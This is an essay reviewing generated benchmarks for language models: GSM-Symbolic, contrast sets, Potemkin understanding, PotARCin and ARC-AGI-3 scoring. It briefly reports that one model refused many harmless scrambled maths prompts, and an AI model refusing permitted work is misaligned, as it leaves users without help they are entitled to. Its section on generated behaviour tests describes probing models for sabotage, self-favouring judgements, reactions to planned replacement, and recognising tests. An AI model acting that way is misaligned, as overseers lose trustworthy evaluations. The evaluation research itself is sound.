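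In a reply on ICLR Blogposts, *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov showed that chance alone would produce that much variation. If a model has probability *p* of answering each of *N* questions correctly, independently of the others, the standard deviation of its score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *N*).

For Gemma2-9b, with *p* = 0.791 and *N* = 100, this is about 4 points. The observed figure was 3.

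Ivanova and colleagues then tested each model's change in score separately. Three of the 25 did significantly worse on the variants and one did significantly better. That count may be too high, because what looks like a copying error in the original results table affects two of the four significant results. The table gives the base models Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b exactly the same average and spread on the variants as their instruction-tuned versions, although their scores on the original questions differ by 17 and 13 points. Ivanova and colleagues did find weak evidence of a general decline when they analysed the models together.

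Mirzadeh and colleagues have since accepted that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions. They reject those assumptions because they think a solver that understands a question should get every version of it right. That standard is too strict if arithmetic slips count as failures of understanding.

Arithmetic matters here because the variants contain larger numbers. When most combinations fail a template's conditions, the designer has to widen the ranges to get enough instances, as Mirzadeh and colleagues say they did. In the template they print, about a child's toys, the original total was 62, but new totals range from 100 to 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the sums in that template right 82.1% of the time with the printed ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. This 4.5-point gap is most of the model's overall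 fall of 5.9 points, although it comes from a single template.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models, using a statistical method that gives each template its own difficulty. Only eight models' scores changed significantly, even before correcting for running twenty tests. The numbers in the variants were indeed larger, and accounting for this removed the effect in four of the eight.

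Large numbers do not explain the fall in some models' scores. Gemma2-9b got 98.9% of its individual calculations right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. On a four-step problem, that difference would lower its score by about 2 points, but its score fell by 8. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for the fall except patterns learned from training data. GSM-Symbolic is therefore reasonable evidence that a few small models from 2024 relied on familiar questions, but poor evidence about language models in general.

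### Whether current models still fall

GPT-4o scored almost as well when the names and numbers changed, and newer leading models also do well under most changes of wording. In *MathRobust-LV* (2025), rewording maths problems lowered GPT-5's score by less than 1% and the scores of two Claude models by 3.27%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose slightly.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko et al., 2026) keeps the numbers and scrambles the text instead. It applies 13 transformations to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, such as spelling every word backwards or writing the question in a zigzag across a grid. Each prompt explains how to undo the change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost little accuracy, Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the scrambled prompts, and open-weight models lost up to 54% accuracy on average. However, models have to decode the text as well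 as solve the problem, so a lower score doesn't show that their mathematics is fragile.

Researchers have found larger drops when they looked for them. Štefánik and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 dropped from 100% to 60% on one rephrased olympiad problem, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 60% to 30% on another when the problem contained typing errors. They chose these examples to show that their templates can mislead strong models, so the figures don't measure how often such drops happen.

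Mondorf and colleagues developed a method for finding variants that a model handles badly. They record the model's internal state on 200 variants that it solves correctly. Then they change a question one slot at a time, keeping the versions on which the model's state is furthest from those recorded. In older open models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the variants they found lowered scores by up to five times as much as random variants did. The search estimates how badly a model can do, so its results are not comparable with an ordinary score from a random sample, which estimates average performance. A buyer who needs reliability may care more about the search results.

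### When the generator changes the task

A drop in scores on variants means little if the variants test something different. Mirzadeh and colleagues ran into this problem with GSM-NoOp, a version of their test that adds a clause meant to be irrelevant. In one question, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct answer counts all the kiwis, but many models subtracted the five small ones. GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.1%.

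*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) suggests that many of these clauses were ambiguous rather than irrelevant. Since the original questions were never released, its author had Claude Opus 4.6 write new clauses for 945 questions, then asked GPT-5.5 which clauses were irrelevant. Only 117 passed. One rejected clause said that three of a player's baskets had been "reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers", which could well change the player's score. Accuracy on the full set fell about as much as in 2024. On the 117, it fell by between 0 and 2 percentage points for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, too little to distinguish from zero. The filter was strict and may also have removed some fair but difficult clauses. A second auditor would have kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, but the falls on that larger set were also indistinguishable from zero.

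Puzzles that leave the rule unstated are even easier to change by accident. In the ARC-AGI-1 task a85d4709, each demonstration is a 3×3 grid with one grey cell in each row. The grey cell's position (left, middle or right) determines the colour of the whole row in the answer. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) compares the generators that two projects have written for this task.

- ARC-GEN keeps the three-by-three grid and moves the grey cells.
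- RE-ARC produces grids of varying width. It divides each row into three regions and colours the row according to the region that holds the odd cell.

The two rules give the same answers on every demonstration. On a grid nine cells wide, RE-ARC treats a marked cell in the fourth column as "middle". Someone who has seen only three-by-three grids could just as sensibly suppose that "middle" means the exact centre. A solver could therefore understand everything the demonstrations show and still fail RE-ARC's version.

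Generators that broaden a rule are useful for testing how far a system extends what it has learned, but the score then measures agreement with one designer's extension of the rule. For their own test, Beger and colleagues require new examples to stay close to the demonstrations. They accept a program that computes the answers only if it matches the original examples, about 250 ARC-GEN pairs, and 50 fresh samples. They found such a program for 394 of the 400 tasks and wrote the other six themselves. These checks can catch a wrong answer key, but they cannot establish that the demonstrations fit only one rule.

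### Learning the generator

A more serious problem is that a system can learn the generator itself, even when the generator has no faults. The clearest measurements of this come from video games, because a program can build as many levels as a researcher wants.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). It is a game with procedurally generated levels in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on new ones. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and a gap remained even at 16,000. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment with Procgen, a set of 16 such games. In some games, agents needed as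 many as 10,000 training levels before they did as well on unseen levels as on familiar ones.

These experiments support generated tests in one respect, since unseen levels reveal when an agent that has practised on a few hundred levels has failed to generalise. They also show that such tests are limited, because a developer can easily generate ten thousand practice levels once the generator is public. An agent that then does as well on unseen levels as on the practice ones has shown only that it can play that one game.

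An agent trained on generated levels may not have learned the game its designers had in mind. In CoinRun, the coin always lies at the far end of the level. When Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) moved it elsewhere in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents often ran past it to the end. Testing on more ordinary levels could not have revealed this, because the generator never varied the coin's position.

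Language models can overfit to task families in the same way. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 instances from 50 templates, each with one more clause than the usual questions. The model improved slightly on other templates with one extra clause, but got worse on questions with two.

In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test with Reasoning Gym, a library of programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. Their method, SMITH, trains a model to write a small Python function from four solved examples and then to use these functions on harder questions. The model trained on 13 families of puzzles, such as Tower of Hanoi and number-base conversion, and the researchers withheld ten others, including calendar arithmetic and syllogisms. All four systems below use the same small model, Qwen3-4B.

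| System | 13 practised families | 10 withheld families |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, no extra training | 58.0% | 55.7% |
| CRAFT, which writes functions without extra training | 74.1% | 76.5% |
| ReTool, trained on a larger model's solutions | 92.2% | 63.2% |
| SMITH | 85.2% | 79.9% |

The untrained model scored about the same on both groups of families, so the comparison is fair. ReTool beat it by 34 points on the practised families but by only 7.5 on the withheld ones. SMITH beat it by 27 points on the practised families and 24 on the withheld ones. A test on only the 13 practised families would have ranked ReTool first, even with fresh instances every time.

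Training on generated families can therefore teach skills that transfer to other families, but the table shows that SMITH's training deserves less credit than those 24 points suggest. CRAFT had no extra training and came within 3.4 points of SMITH on the withheld families, so much of the benefit seems to come from writing functions, with or without the training. The withheld families also come from the same library as the others, and most are short puzzles that suit a Python function.

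### Combining skills

One way to make a generator harder to learn is to have it combine skills rather than fill in numbers. In *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023), the tester draws a topic, such as duelling, and a few random skills from a list, such as using a metaphor or showing self-serving bias. The model has to write a few sentences on the topic that display all the skills, and another model grades the result.

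The number of combinations grows quickly. Choosing four skills from a list of 100 gives

(100 × 99 × 98 × 97) ÷ (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 3,921,225 sets.

If a model's training text contained good answers for 100,000 of these sets, a random draw would hit one of them about 2.6% of the time. A model that succeeds on half of the draws therefore cannot be relying on stored answers alone. Yu and colleagues made a similar argument about GPT-4, which did reasonably well with five skills at once.

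The argument holds only if the draws are random and the combinations are rare in ordinary text. Some skills often occur together, so a model's training data could contain many more of the combinations than it appears. A designer can reduce this problem by leaving out the most common skills.

With 3,921,225 possible sets of four skills, a model cannot rely on memorised answers, but the sets may not be that many different problems. Every set shares three of its four skills with 384 others. There are only 100 skills and 4,950 pairs of them, few enough for a developer to generate practice texts for every pair. A model might also learn one general recipe, such as giving each skill its own clause, and apply it to any set. That would be a real ability to combine skills, and more than the pencil template requires, but it would be limited to listed skills in short texts. Success would not show that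 the model could learn a skill missing from the list.

### Generated tests of behaviour

Safety researchers use generators to test how a model behaves as well as what it can do. Anthropic's Bloom, an open-source tool released in December 2025, starts from a written description of a behaviour, such as sabotaging a long task or favouring itself when asked to judge several models. One model analyses the description and writes scenarios in which the behaviour might appear. Another simulates the user and any tools in a conversation with the tested model. A judge model scores each conversation, and the main result is the share of conversations in which the behaviour clearly occurs.

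New scenarios help keep a model from scoring well only because it has learned to behave well in a few published ones. A developer could train a model to respond properly to a well-known test, such as one in which an assistant learns from a company's emails that someone plans to replace it, without changing what the model does elsewhere. Varying the scenarios also keeps one accidental detail, such as the wording of an email, from deciding the result.

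These tests have the same weaknesses as generated maths problems. Scenarios written by one model may share a style that the tested model recognises as a test, however many there are. A new scenario can also change what is being tested, since refusing an order to delete files is sabotage in one story and sensible caution in another. A program can compute the right answers for arithmetic templates, but a judge model has to grade these conversations, so people need to read a sample of them and check its verdicts.

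## Asking several different questions about one rule

Even 50,000 instances of a template contain only one kind of question. A designer can add other kinds by keeping the rule fixed and varying what the system has to do with it. In the pencil template, the system has to work out that 5 boxes, each with 3 red and 4 blue pencils, hold 35 pencils in total. The designer could also ask it to write out the formula, judge whether 32 is a correct answer, correct that answer, make up a new problem with its answer, or choose the contents of a box so that 5 identical boxes hold 35 pencils.

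One shortcut may still answer several of these questions. A table of stored answers is enough to reject 32 and to find a box that gives 35, but it does not contain the formula. The design works only if the questions differ enough that no single shortcut answers them all.

### Contrast sets

An early version of the idea changes the item rather than the question. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) addresses accidental patterns in language datasets. In DROP, a test of reading and counting, for example, 2 is the most common answer to questions that begin "How many". Collecting more items in the same way would reproduce such patterns, so the researchers had experts on each dataset, usually its makers, slightly alter existing test items, in most cases so that the correct answer changed.

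One item pairs two photographs with the statement that one of them shows two chow dogs, alike in colour and pose, facing each other. The statement is true, but changing "chow dogs" to "cats", or "two" to "three", makes it false. The original and its altered versions form a contrast set, and a model passes the set only if it gets every version right.

Across ten datasets, strong models of the time scored 5 to 26 points lower on the altered items. On the photograph questions, accuracy fell from 76.4% to 61.1%, and the model passed 30.1% of the sets. The researchers also tested themselves on four of the datasets, and their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, so the changes had not made the items much harder for people.

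Contrast sets can also reveal what a model is doing wrong. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last phrase belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". A grammar parser that scored 95.7% on a standard test got both sentences right in only 17.3% of such pairs. It nearly always attached the phrase to the same word, whatever the phrase meant. However, Gardner and colleagues warn that passing a contrast set does not confirm an ability, because nobody can write every possible variation.

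### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that a short exam can measure a person's understanding because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the mistake.

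To make this precise, they treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks every possible definition or example as valid or invalid. Write *f*₀ for the correct interpretation and *H* for the set of interpretations that people can hold. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions *S* such that

if *f* is in *H* and *f*(*x*) = *f*₀(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*₀.

This guarantee applies only to interpretations in *H*. A model with an interpretation that no person would hold could answer every keystone question correctly and still be wrong about other cases. The paper calls this "Potemkin understanding". It concludes that a test built for people is valid for models if models misunderstand concepts as people do. More precisely, the test is valid if models have only misunderstandings that people also have.

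To look for Potemkin understanding, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When the models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the requests to produce an example and 40% of the requests to edit one. They also got about 28% of the questions on recognising examples wrong, which the paper reports as a 55% failure rate because its scale counts guessing as 100%. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, then recognised that it did not rhyme.

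The argument depends on people behaving differently from the models, but the study did not test any people. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply. It also halves all the published failure rates to undo the scaling, although only the rates for recognising examples had been scaled. The study is good evidence that these models could define concepts they could not reliably use, but without human results it is not good evidence that people would have done better.

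*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested both people and OpenAI's o3 on ConceptARC, a set of simple grid puzzles built around concepts such as "inside and outside". Both had to state the rule in words as well as produce the finished grid. o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles in text form, and people solved 73% from pictures. However, about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or not the one intended, compared with about 7% for people. The 7% could be too low, because the researchers could not classify about a fifth of the rules that people gave.

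In one of those puzzles, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 took the colours that occurred least often and returned the one with the second-smallest code number, which happened to be right. Asking only one question can also make a model look less capable than it is. When o3 worked from pictures, it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%.

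### The five questions in PotARCin

People had to judge the rules in that experiment by hand. Beger and colleagues designed PotARCin so that a program could mark the answers to several questions about each rule. They used the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has a generator, which makes new pairs of grids that follow the rule, and a verifier, which turns any input grid into the correct output. A model sees the puzzle's demonstrations and answers five questions about them, each in a separate conversation.

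| Question | What the model has to do | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Define | Write a Python program that applies the rule to any grid | The program gives the right output for the demonstrations, the original test grid, about 250 stored ARC-GEN pairs and 50 fresh samples |
| Classify | Say whether each of five pairs follows the rule | All five judgements are right |
| Generate | Make a new pair that follows the rule | The verifier turns the model's input into the model's output, and the pair does not copy a demonstration |
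| Edit | Repair a pair that breaks the rule | The verifier accepts the repaired pair, and no more than 70% of the cells in either grid differ from the faulty version |
| Invert | Find an input that would produce a given output | The verifier turns the model's input into that output |

In the grey-cell puzzle, the position of a grey cell determines the colour of its row. The original question is to work out the row colours from the grey cells, and the inverted question is to use the row colours to work out where the grey cells were.

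Classifying and editing need faulty pairs that look plausible. PotARCin makes them in five ways:

- It pairs an input with the output of a different, similar-looking instance of the same puzzle.
- It takes a pair from another puzzle with a similar rule.
- It uses a wrong answer that a person gave to the same puzzle in an earlier study.
- It deletes part of a verifier and runs what is left.
- It recolours one cell, together with any connected cells of the same colour.

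The intact verifier then confirms that the pair breaks the rule. Editing uses only the last three methods. People's wrong answers were generally the hardest to spot, perhaps because they often come from a sensible but mistaken reading of the rule.

### Five models on old and new puzzles

The joint pass rate in PotARCin is the share of puzzles for which a model passes all five questions. The original ARC question is not one of the five, and its score appears separately as output accuracy. Beger and colleagues ran everything twice and combined the results. They also wrote 50 new puzzles, called P-ARC, each with a generator, a verifier and three wrong answers made by people.

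| Model | ARC-AGI-1: output accuracy | ARC-AGI-1: joint pass rate | P-ARC: output accuracy | P-ARC: joint pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 17% | 2% |

On the public puzzles, the joint pass rate was 25 to 52 points below output accuracy. The models also ranked differently on the two measures. Gemini and Claude were almost level on output accuracy, but Gemini's joint pass rate was 20.6 points higher. Kimi had the lowest output accuracy, yet its joint pass rate was nearly double MiniMax's and about the same as Claude's. With 800 results per model, chance is unlikely to explain the gaps in joint pass rate between Gemini and Claude or between Kimi and MiniMax.

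The P-ARC results are too few to rank the models. Claude's 8% means eight passes in 100 attempts, and its true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 15%. The low joint pass rates suggest that the models could rarely use an unfamiliar rule in all five ways. But output accuracy also fell sharply, and Beger and colleagues judge the new puzzles harder than those in ARC-AGI-1. The difference between the two sets therefore reflects difficulty as well as unfamiliarity, so it does not measure generalisation alone.

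### How much of the fall is arithmetic

Requiring a model to pass several tests at once lowers its score even if nothing is wrong with its understanding. If it has a 90% chance on each of five questions, and the results are independent, it passes all five with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59.

Beger and colleagues therefore calculate an independence baseline for each model by multiplying its five separate pass rates. For Gemini on the public puzzles this gives

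0.792 × 0.759 × 0.880 × 0.858 × 0.882 = 0.40.

Gemini's joint pass rate was 58.2%, well above this baseline. The other four models also exceeded their baselines, by 7 to 19 points, because a model tends to pass all the questions on an easy puzzle and fail several on a hard one. The drop from output accuracy to the joint pass rate therefore does not prove that a model's answers contradict each other, since independent errors would have produced a larger drop.

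The joint pass rate also has an upper limit, the pass rate on the model's weakest question. A model would reach that limit if it answered either all or none of the questions about each rule correctly. Gemini's 58.2% is halfway between its baseline of 40.0% and its limit of 75.9%. Claude's 37.6% is only a fifth of the way from 30.2% to 66.8%, so its failures were spread more evenly over the puzzles. This partly explains why Claude fell behind Gemini even though it did better on editing and inversion.

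Requiring several correct answers to the same kind of question also lowers the score. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles and gave models ten test grids for each. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93.2% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.2%. A model can therefore look inconsistent even when every question is of the same kind.

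The design is justified if five different questions expose more failures than one question asked five times. Beger and colleagues compared the two on 20 puzzles for which GPT-5.4 had passed all five questions, repeating each question ten times. Five different questions exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, against 20.2% for five repeats of a typical question. The difference is statistically significant, but without the generation question the figures are nearly equal, at 15.0% and 14.4%. The comparison covers only one model and 20 selected puzzles, so it is weak evidence that asking different questions exposes more failures than repeating one.

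### Knowing the rule and still getting it wrong

The self-consistency analysis in PotARCin uses cases where a model wrote a correct program for the rule, meaning one that works on the demonstrations and the original test grid. Beger and colleagues checked whether the model's other answers agreed with that program. On the public puzzles, correct answers agreed with it 99.1% of the time and wrong answers only 21.1% of the time. They take this as direct evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly.

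The contrast between 99.1% and 21.1% is less informative than it looks, because a correct program must disagree with a wrong answer. Most of the remaining agreement probably comes from programs that pass the examples but fail on other grids. A more useful measure is how often a model with a correct program gave a wrong answer elsewhere, which readers can calculate from the published counts.

| Question | Wrong answers after a correct program, public puzzles | Wrong answers after a correct program, P-ARC |
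|---|---|---|
| Classify (single judgements) | 7% | 19% |
| Generate | 16% | 40% |
| Invert | 10% | 30% |

Across the five models, the average overall failure rate on the public puzzles was 24% for generation and 15% for inversion. On puzzles where a model wrote a correct program, it therefore failed only about a third less often. This is the paper's best evidence that one correct answer does not guarantee the others. The P-ARC percentages are based on only 128 correct programs, nearly half of them Claude's.

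A model may fail some of these questions even though it understands the rule. A computer executes the program that the model writes, but the model has to fill in the grids for the other questions itself. It may misplace a cell, just as a person who can explain long multiplication still makes slips when doing it. A researcher studying whether models form abstract rules needs to distinguish such slips from a lack of understanding, while a buyer who needs the rule applied reliably will care about both.

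### Effort, marking and human results

Beger and colleagues used low reasoning effort for most of the tests to save money, so the scores do not show the best these models could do. Claude's joint pass rate on the public puzzles fell from 37.6% to 21.8% when it ran without its thinking budget. The paper also has no results for the stronger models released since.

The five questions differ in strictness. A program must handle hundreds of grids, while inversion requires a single correct input. Models often make generation and inversion easier by producing the simplest valid grids. Classification requires five correct judgements, so a model with an independent 95% chance of getting each one right would pass only 77% of puzzles. But most of the pairs are faulty, and a model that rejected every pair would pass 19% of the public puzzles and 16% of P-ARC. MiniMax passed only 14% on P-ARC and Gemini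 19%, so their classification scores there are almost no evidence of whether they recognised the rules.

Some judgements marked wrong may be reasonable, since a pair that breaks the designer's rule may follow another rule that fits the demonstrations just as well. The choice of test grids also matters. Only about 3% of the models' programs passed when the researchers checked them against RE-ARC's broader versions of the puzzles.

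Nobody has reported how people do on the five questions. Two or three colleagues usually tried each P-ARC puzzle, and the team kept it if at least one of them produced the right output. The team did not measure how many ordinary people could solve the puzzles, or how many solvers could also write a program, spot faulty pairs and work backwards. Many people who can solve a grid puzzle cannot program. Like the Potemkin study, PotARCin therefore relies on an untested expectation about people when it argues that the failures are unlike human ones.

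### Training on all five questions

A developer could train a model on all five questions as easily as on one, because the code, puzzles and exact prompts are public and the verifiers can mark every practice attempt automatically.

Training on a particular puzzle can make a model more consistent at solving it. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small model with 18 million parameters on examples from their 1,600 ConceptARC puzzles. With three examples per puzzle, it solved all ten test grids for 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples per puzzle, it did so for 58.3%, more than twice the rate of Qwen3.5-27B, which had seen only three examples per puzzle. The test grids were new, but the small model had trained on the same rules.

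If a developer trained a model on the five question types with other rules, a high joint pass rate on new puzzles would still be some evidence that the model can work out new rules from demonstrations. But it would no longer show that the model can use a rule in a way it has not practised, which is the main reason for asking different questions. Some of the gain might also come from learning what a recoloured patch or the output of a damaged program usually looks like, which would let the model reject such pairs without working out the puzzle. Gardner and colleagues similarly provided no contrast sets for training, because models could have learned new shortcuts from them.

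To restore what the design had lost, the designer would need both new rules and a kind of question held back from training, such as asking what would change if one step of the rule were reversed. The designer would then compare scores on that kind with scores on the kinds used in training. P-ARC can no longer provide even the new rules for future models, because its puzzles, generators, verifiers and written solutions are now public.

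## Levels that build on what was learned before

A designer can use rules that no system has practised and let the system discover them during the test. Suppose a game shows a coloured block on a grid, with no instructions. In level 1 the player finds that the block slides until it hits a wall. Level 2 adds a switch that turns the block red, and level 3 adds a door that only red blocks can pass. In level 4 the player has to slide a block onto the switch and then through the door. A player who remembers the earlier levels can plan the whole route, but one who has forgotten them must experiment again, so the number of moves on later levels depends on how much the player has learned.

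With generated games such as CoinRun, agents usually practise on many levels before the test. In ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, all the practice is supposed to happen during the test. Leading models scored below 1% at release. By September, one model had scored 99.9%, but only with software that preserved its reasoning between moves.

### Games without instructions

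*ARC-AGI-3* describes 135 small games from the Foundation's own studio. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and makes one move per turn. Each game uses some of seven actions: five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. The prompt for AI systems begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and explains how to submit a move, but not the rules or what counts as winning.

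A player therefore has to experiment, work out how the game responds, guess the goal and plan a route to it. To keep the players' starting knowledge roughly equal, the designers avoid words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". The games rely instead on ideas that nearly everyone shares, for example that objects persist, fall and bounce, and that a closed shape has an inside.

Every game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial, easy enough that random key presses sometimes complete it. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Each game must also contain several mechanisms, and the designers consider it a fault if a game only repeats one mechanism on a larger scale.

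Testers could start some players at level 4 to measure how much the later levels depend on the earlier ones. If those players needed no more moves than players who had completed levels 1 to 3, the earlier levels would have taught nothing useful.

### Checks on each game

Before a game enters the test, a program plays it by making random moves. The program must not win any level except the tutorial within a million moves. Another program represents each level as a network, with a node for every state of the game and a link for every move, and uses it to estimate how often a random player would win. The limit is one win in 10,000 attempts. Tutorial levels can exceed this limit. For example, a random player wins the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 attempts.

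These checks rule out luck, but a program can search more cleverly than at random. In a preview competition in the summer of 2025, teams could study three public games, and the organisers scored their agents on three hidden ones. The winner, StochasticGoose from the research company Tufa Labs, used a small neural network that learned which actions were likely to change the picture. It completed 18 levels and scored 12.58%. The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, built a map of the states it had visited and scored 6.71%. Both tried as many moves as they could to find a winning combination. The finished benchmark discourages this approach by penalising wasted moves.

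The designers also check that each new game differs from the others. They consider two games too similar if one program that solves both is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined end to end. If *L* is the length of a program, a pair fails when

*L*(both) ≤ ½ × (*L*(first) + *L*(second)).

Suppose two games each have a 100-line solution. If a single 100-line program solves both, the games don't count as different. If the two solutions share 80 lines and each needs 20 of its own, a program for both takes 80 + 20 + 20 = 120 lines, so the games count as different even though four-fifths of each solution is the same.

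If the programs are as short as possible, the rule can reject almost nothing but duplicates. A program that solves both games also solves each of them, so it can't be shorter than the longer of the two separate solutions, which is at least half their total. The programs people write are rarely that short, so the rule may reject more in practice, but it still leaves a lot of room for methods that work across many of the games.

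Finally, ten members of the public try each game, and at least two must complete every level without help. The Foundation recruited 486 people in San Francisco and tested 414 candidate games on them. The requirement is modest, since a game that only one person in ten can solve would still pass about 26% of the time.

### Counting moves

The score depends on how many levels an AI system completes and how many moves it needs, compared with people who were also playing for the first time. Let *h* be the human baseline for a level and *a* the number of moves the system took. Then

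level score = (*h* ÷ *a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

A level that the system does not complete scores zero. The score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores, in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. This score can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the system completed. The final score is the average over all games.

For example, a game might have five levels and a human baseline of 10 moves on each. An agent might complete the first three levels in 10, 20 and 40 moves, then fail the fourth.

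| Level | Moves | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.0625 | 3 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | not completed | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | not reached | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 1.6875 and the weights add up to 15, so the agent scores 1.6875 ÷ 15 = 11.25%. It completed three of the five levels, but they were the easy ones and it played two of them inefficiently. If it had matched the human baseline on all three, it would have scored 6 ÷ 15 = 40%.

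The Foundation has published two versions of the maximum level score. The formula in its paper limits the ratio *h* ÷ *a* to 1.15 and then squares it, so a level could score up to 132%. The paper's text limits the level score itself to 115%, as does the current scoring page, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. The difference matters only when an agent uses fast levels to make up for a slow one. For example, an agent that beats the human baseline by a wide margin on levels 1 to 4 can take up to 11 moves on level 5 and still score 100% under the current rule, compared with 16 under the paper's formula.

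Only moves in the game count towards the score. An agent can reason for as long as it likes between moves, or run calculations with any tools it has. The score therefore measures how much experience a system needs within each game, but leaves out its earlier training. Chollet's definition of intelligence includes both.

Because the ratio is squared, a system that completes every level with twice as many moves as the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs five times as many scores 4%. To save money, the Foundation stops attempts that reach five times the baseline. A system that needs 40% more moves than people still scores about 51%, so the forum user momom2 overstates the effect in calling the measure close to binary. momom2's reasoning is that scores fall sharply below the human level and don't reflect differences above it. But very low scores conceal progress, since a model at 1% might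 have completed a few tutorial levels efficiently or many more levels slowly.

### What people score

The Foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans. At least two people did solve each one, but a typical person does not solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones that count towards official scores. All ten players who tried r11l solved it, but only 2 of 14 solved bp35. Across all 25 games, players succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts (42%).

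The human baseline also reflects better play than an average person's. It is the median number of moves among people who completed each level, which excludes those who gave up earlier. The published list shows every attempt for the five games that exactly ten people played. Even if these people had matched or beaten the baseline on every level they finished, the weights on the levels they didn't finish would have limited their average score to about 67%. A model that scores 62.7% on the harder private games is therefore not obviously worse than an ordinary person.

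An earlier, stricter version of the rules took the second-best player as the baseline and capped the score for each level at 100%. The Foundation changed this after finding a level on which an unlucky early choice made the best result impossible. It had also noticed that a player far ahead on every level but one could not reach 100%. The changes raised scores by about half a point.

### From below 1% to 100%

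At release, the best model was Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40%, GPT-5.4 with 0.20% and Grok-4.20 with 0.10%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, also stayed below 1%. Scores then rose quickly.

| 2026 | Model | Minimal set-up | Provider's own memory features |
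|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December results come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. The model wrote down how each game worked as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking its state.

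The two columns of scores differ because of the harness, the software that presents the game to a model and stores the model's notes. The harness matters more here than in most benchmarks because it controls what a model can remember from one move to the next, and the benchmark tests learning, which depends on memory.

### The argument over the harness

At first the Foundation wanted no harness on its official leaderboard. Every model received the same short prompt and no tools, and could carry forward only what it had written in its reply. The Foundation argued that a system with general intelligence should not need special help with a new task. If it got such help, the score would partly measure the intelligence of the people who built the harness. The Foundation also released a program that gets 100% on all the public games by replaying moves that people had made, to show how little a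 score on those games means.

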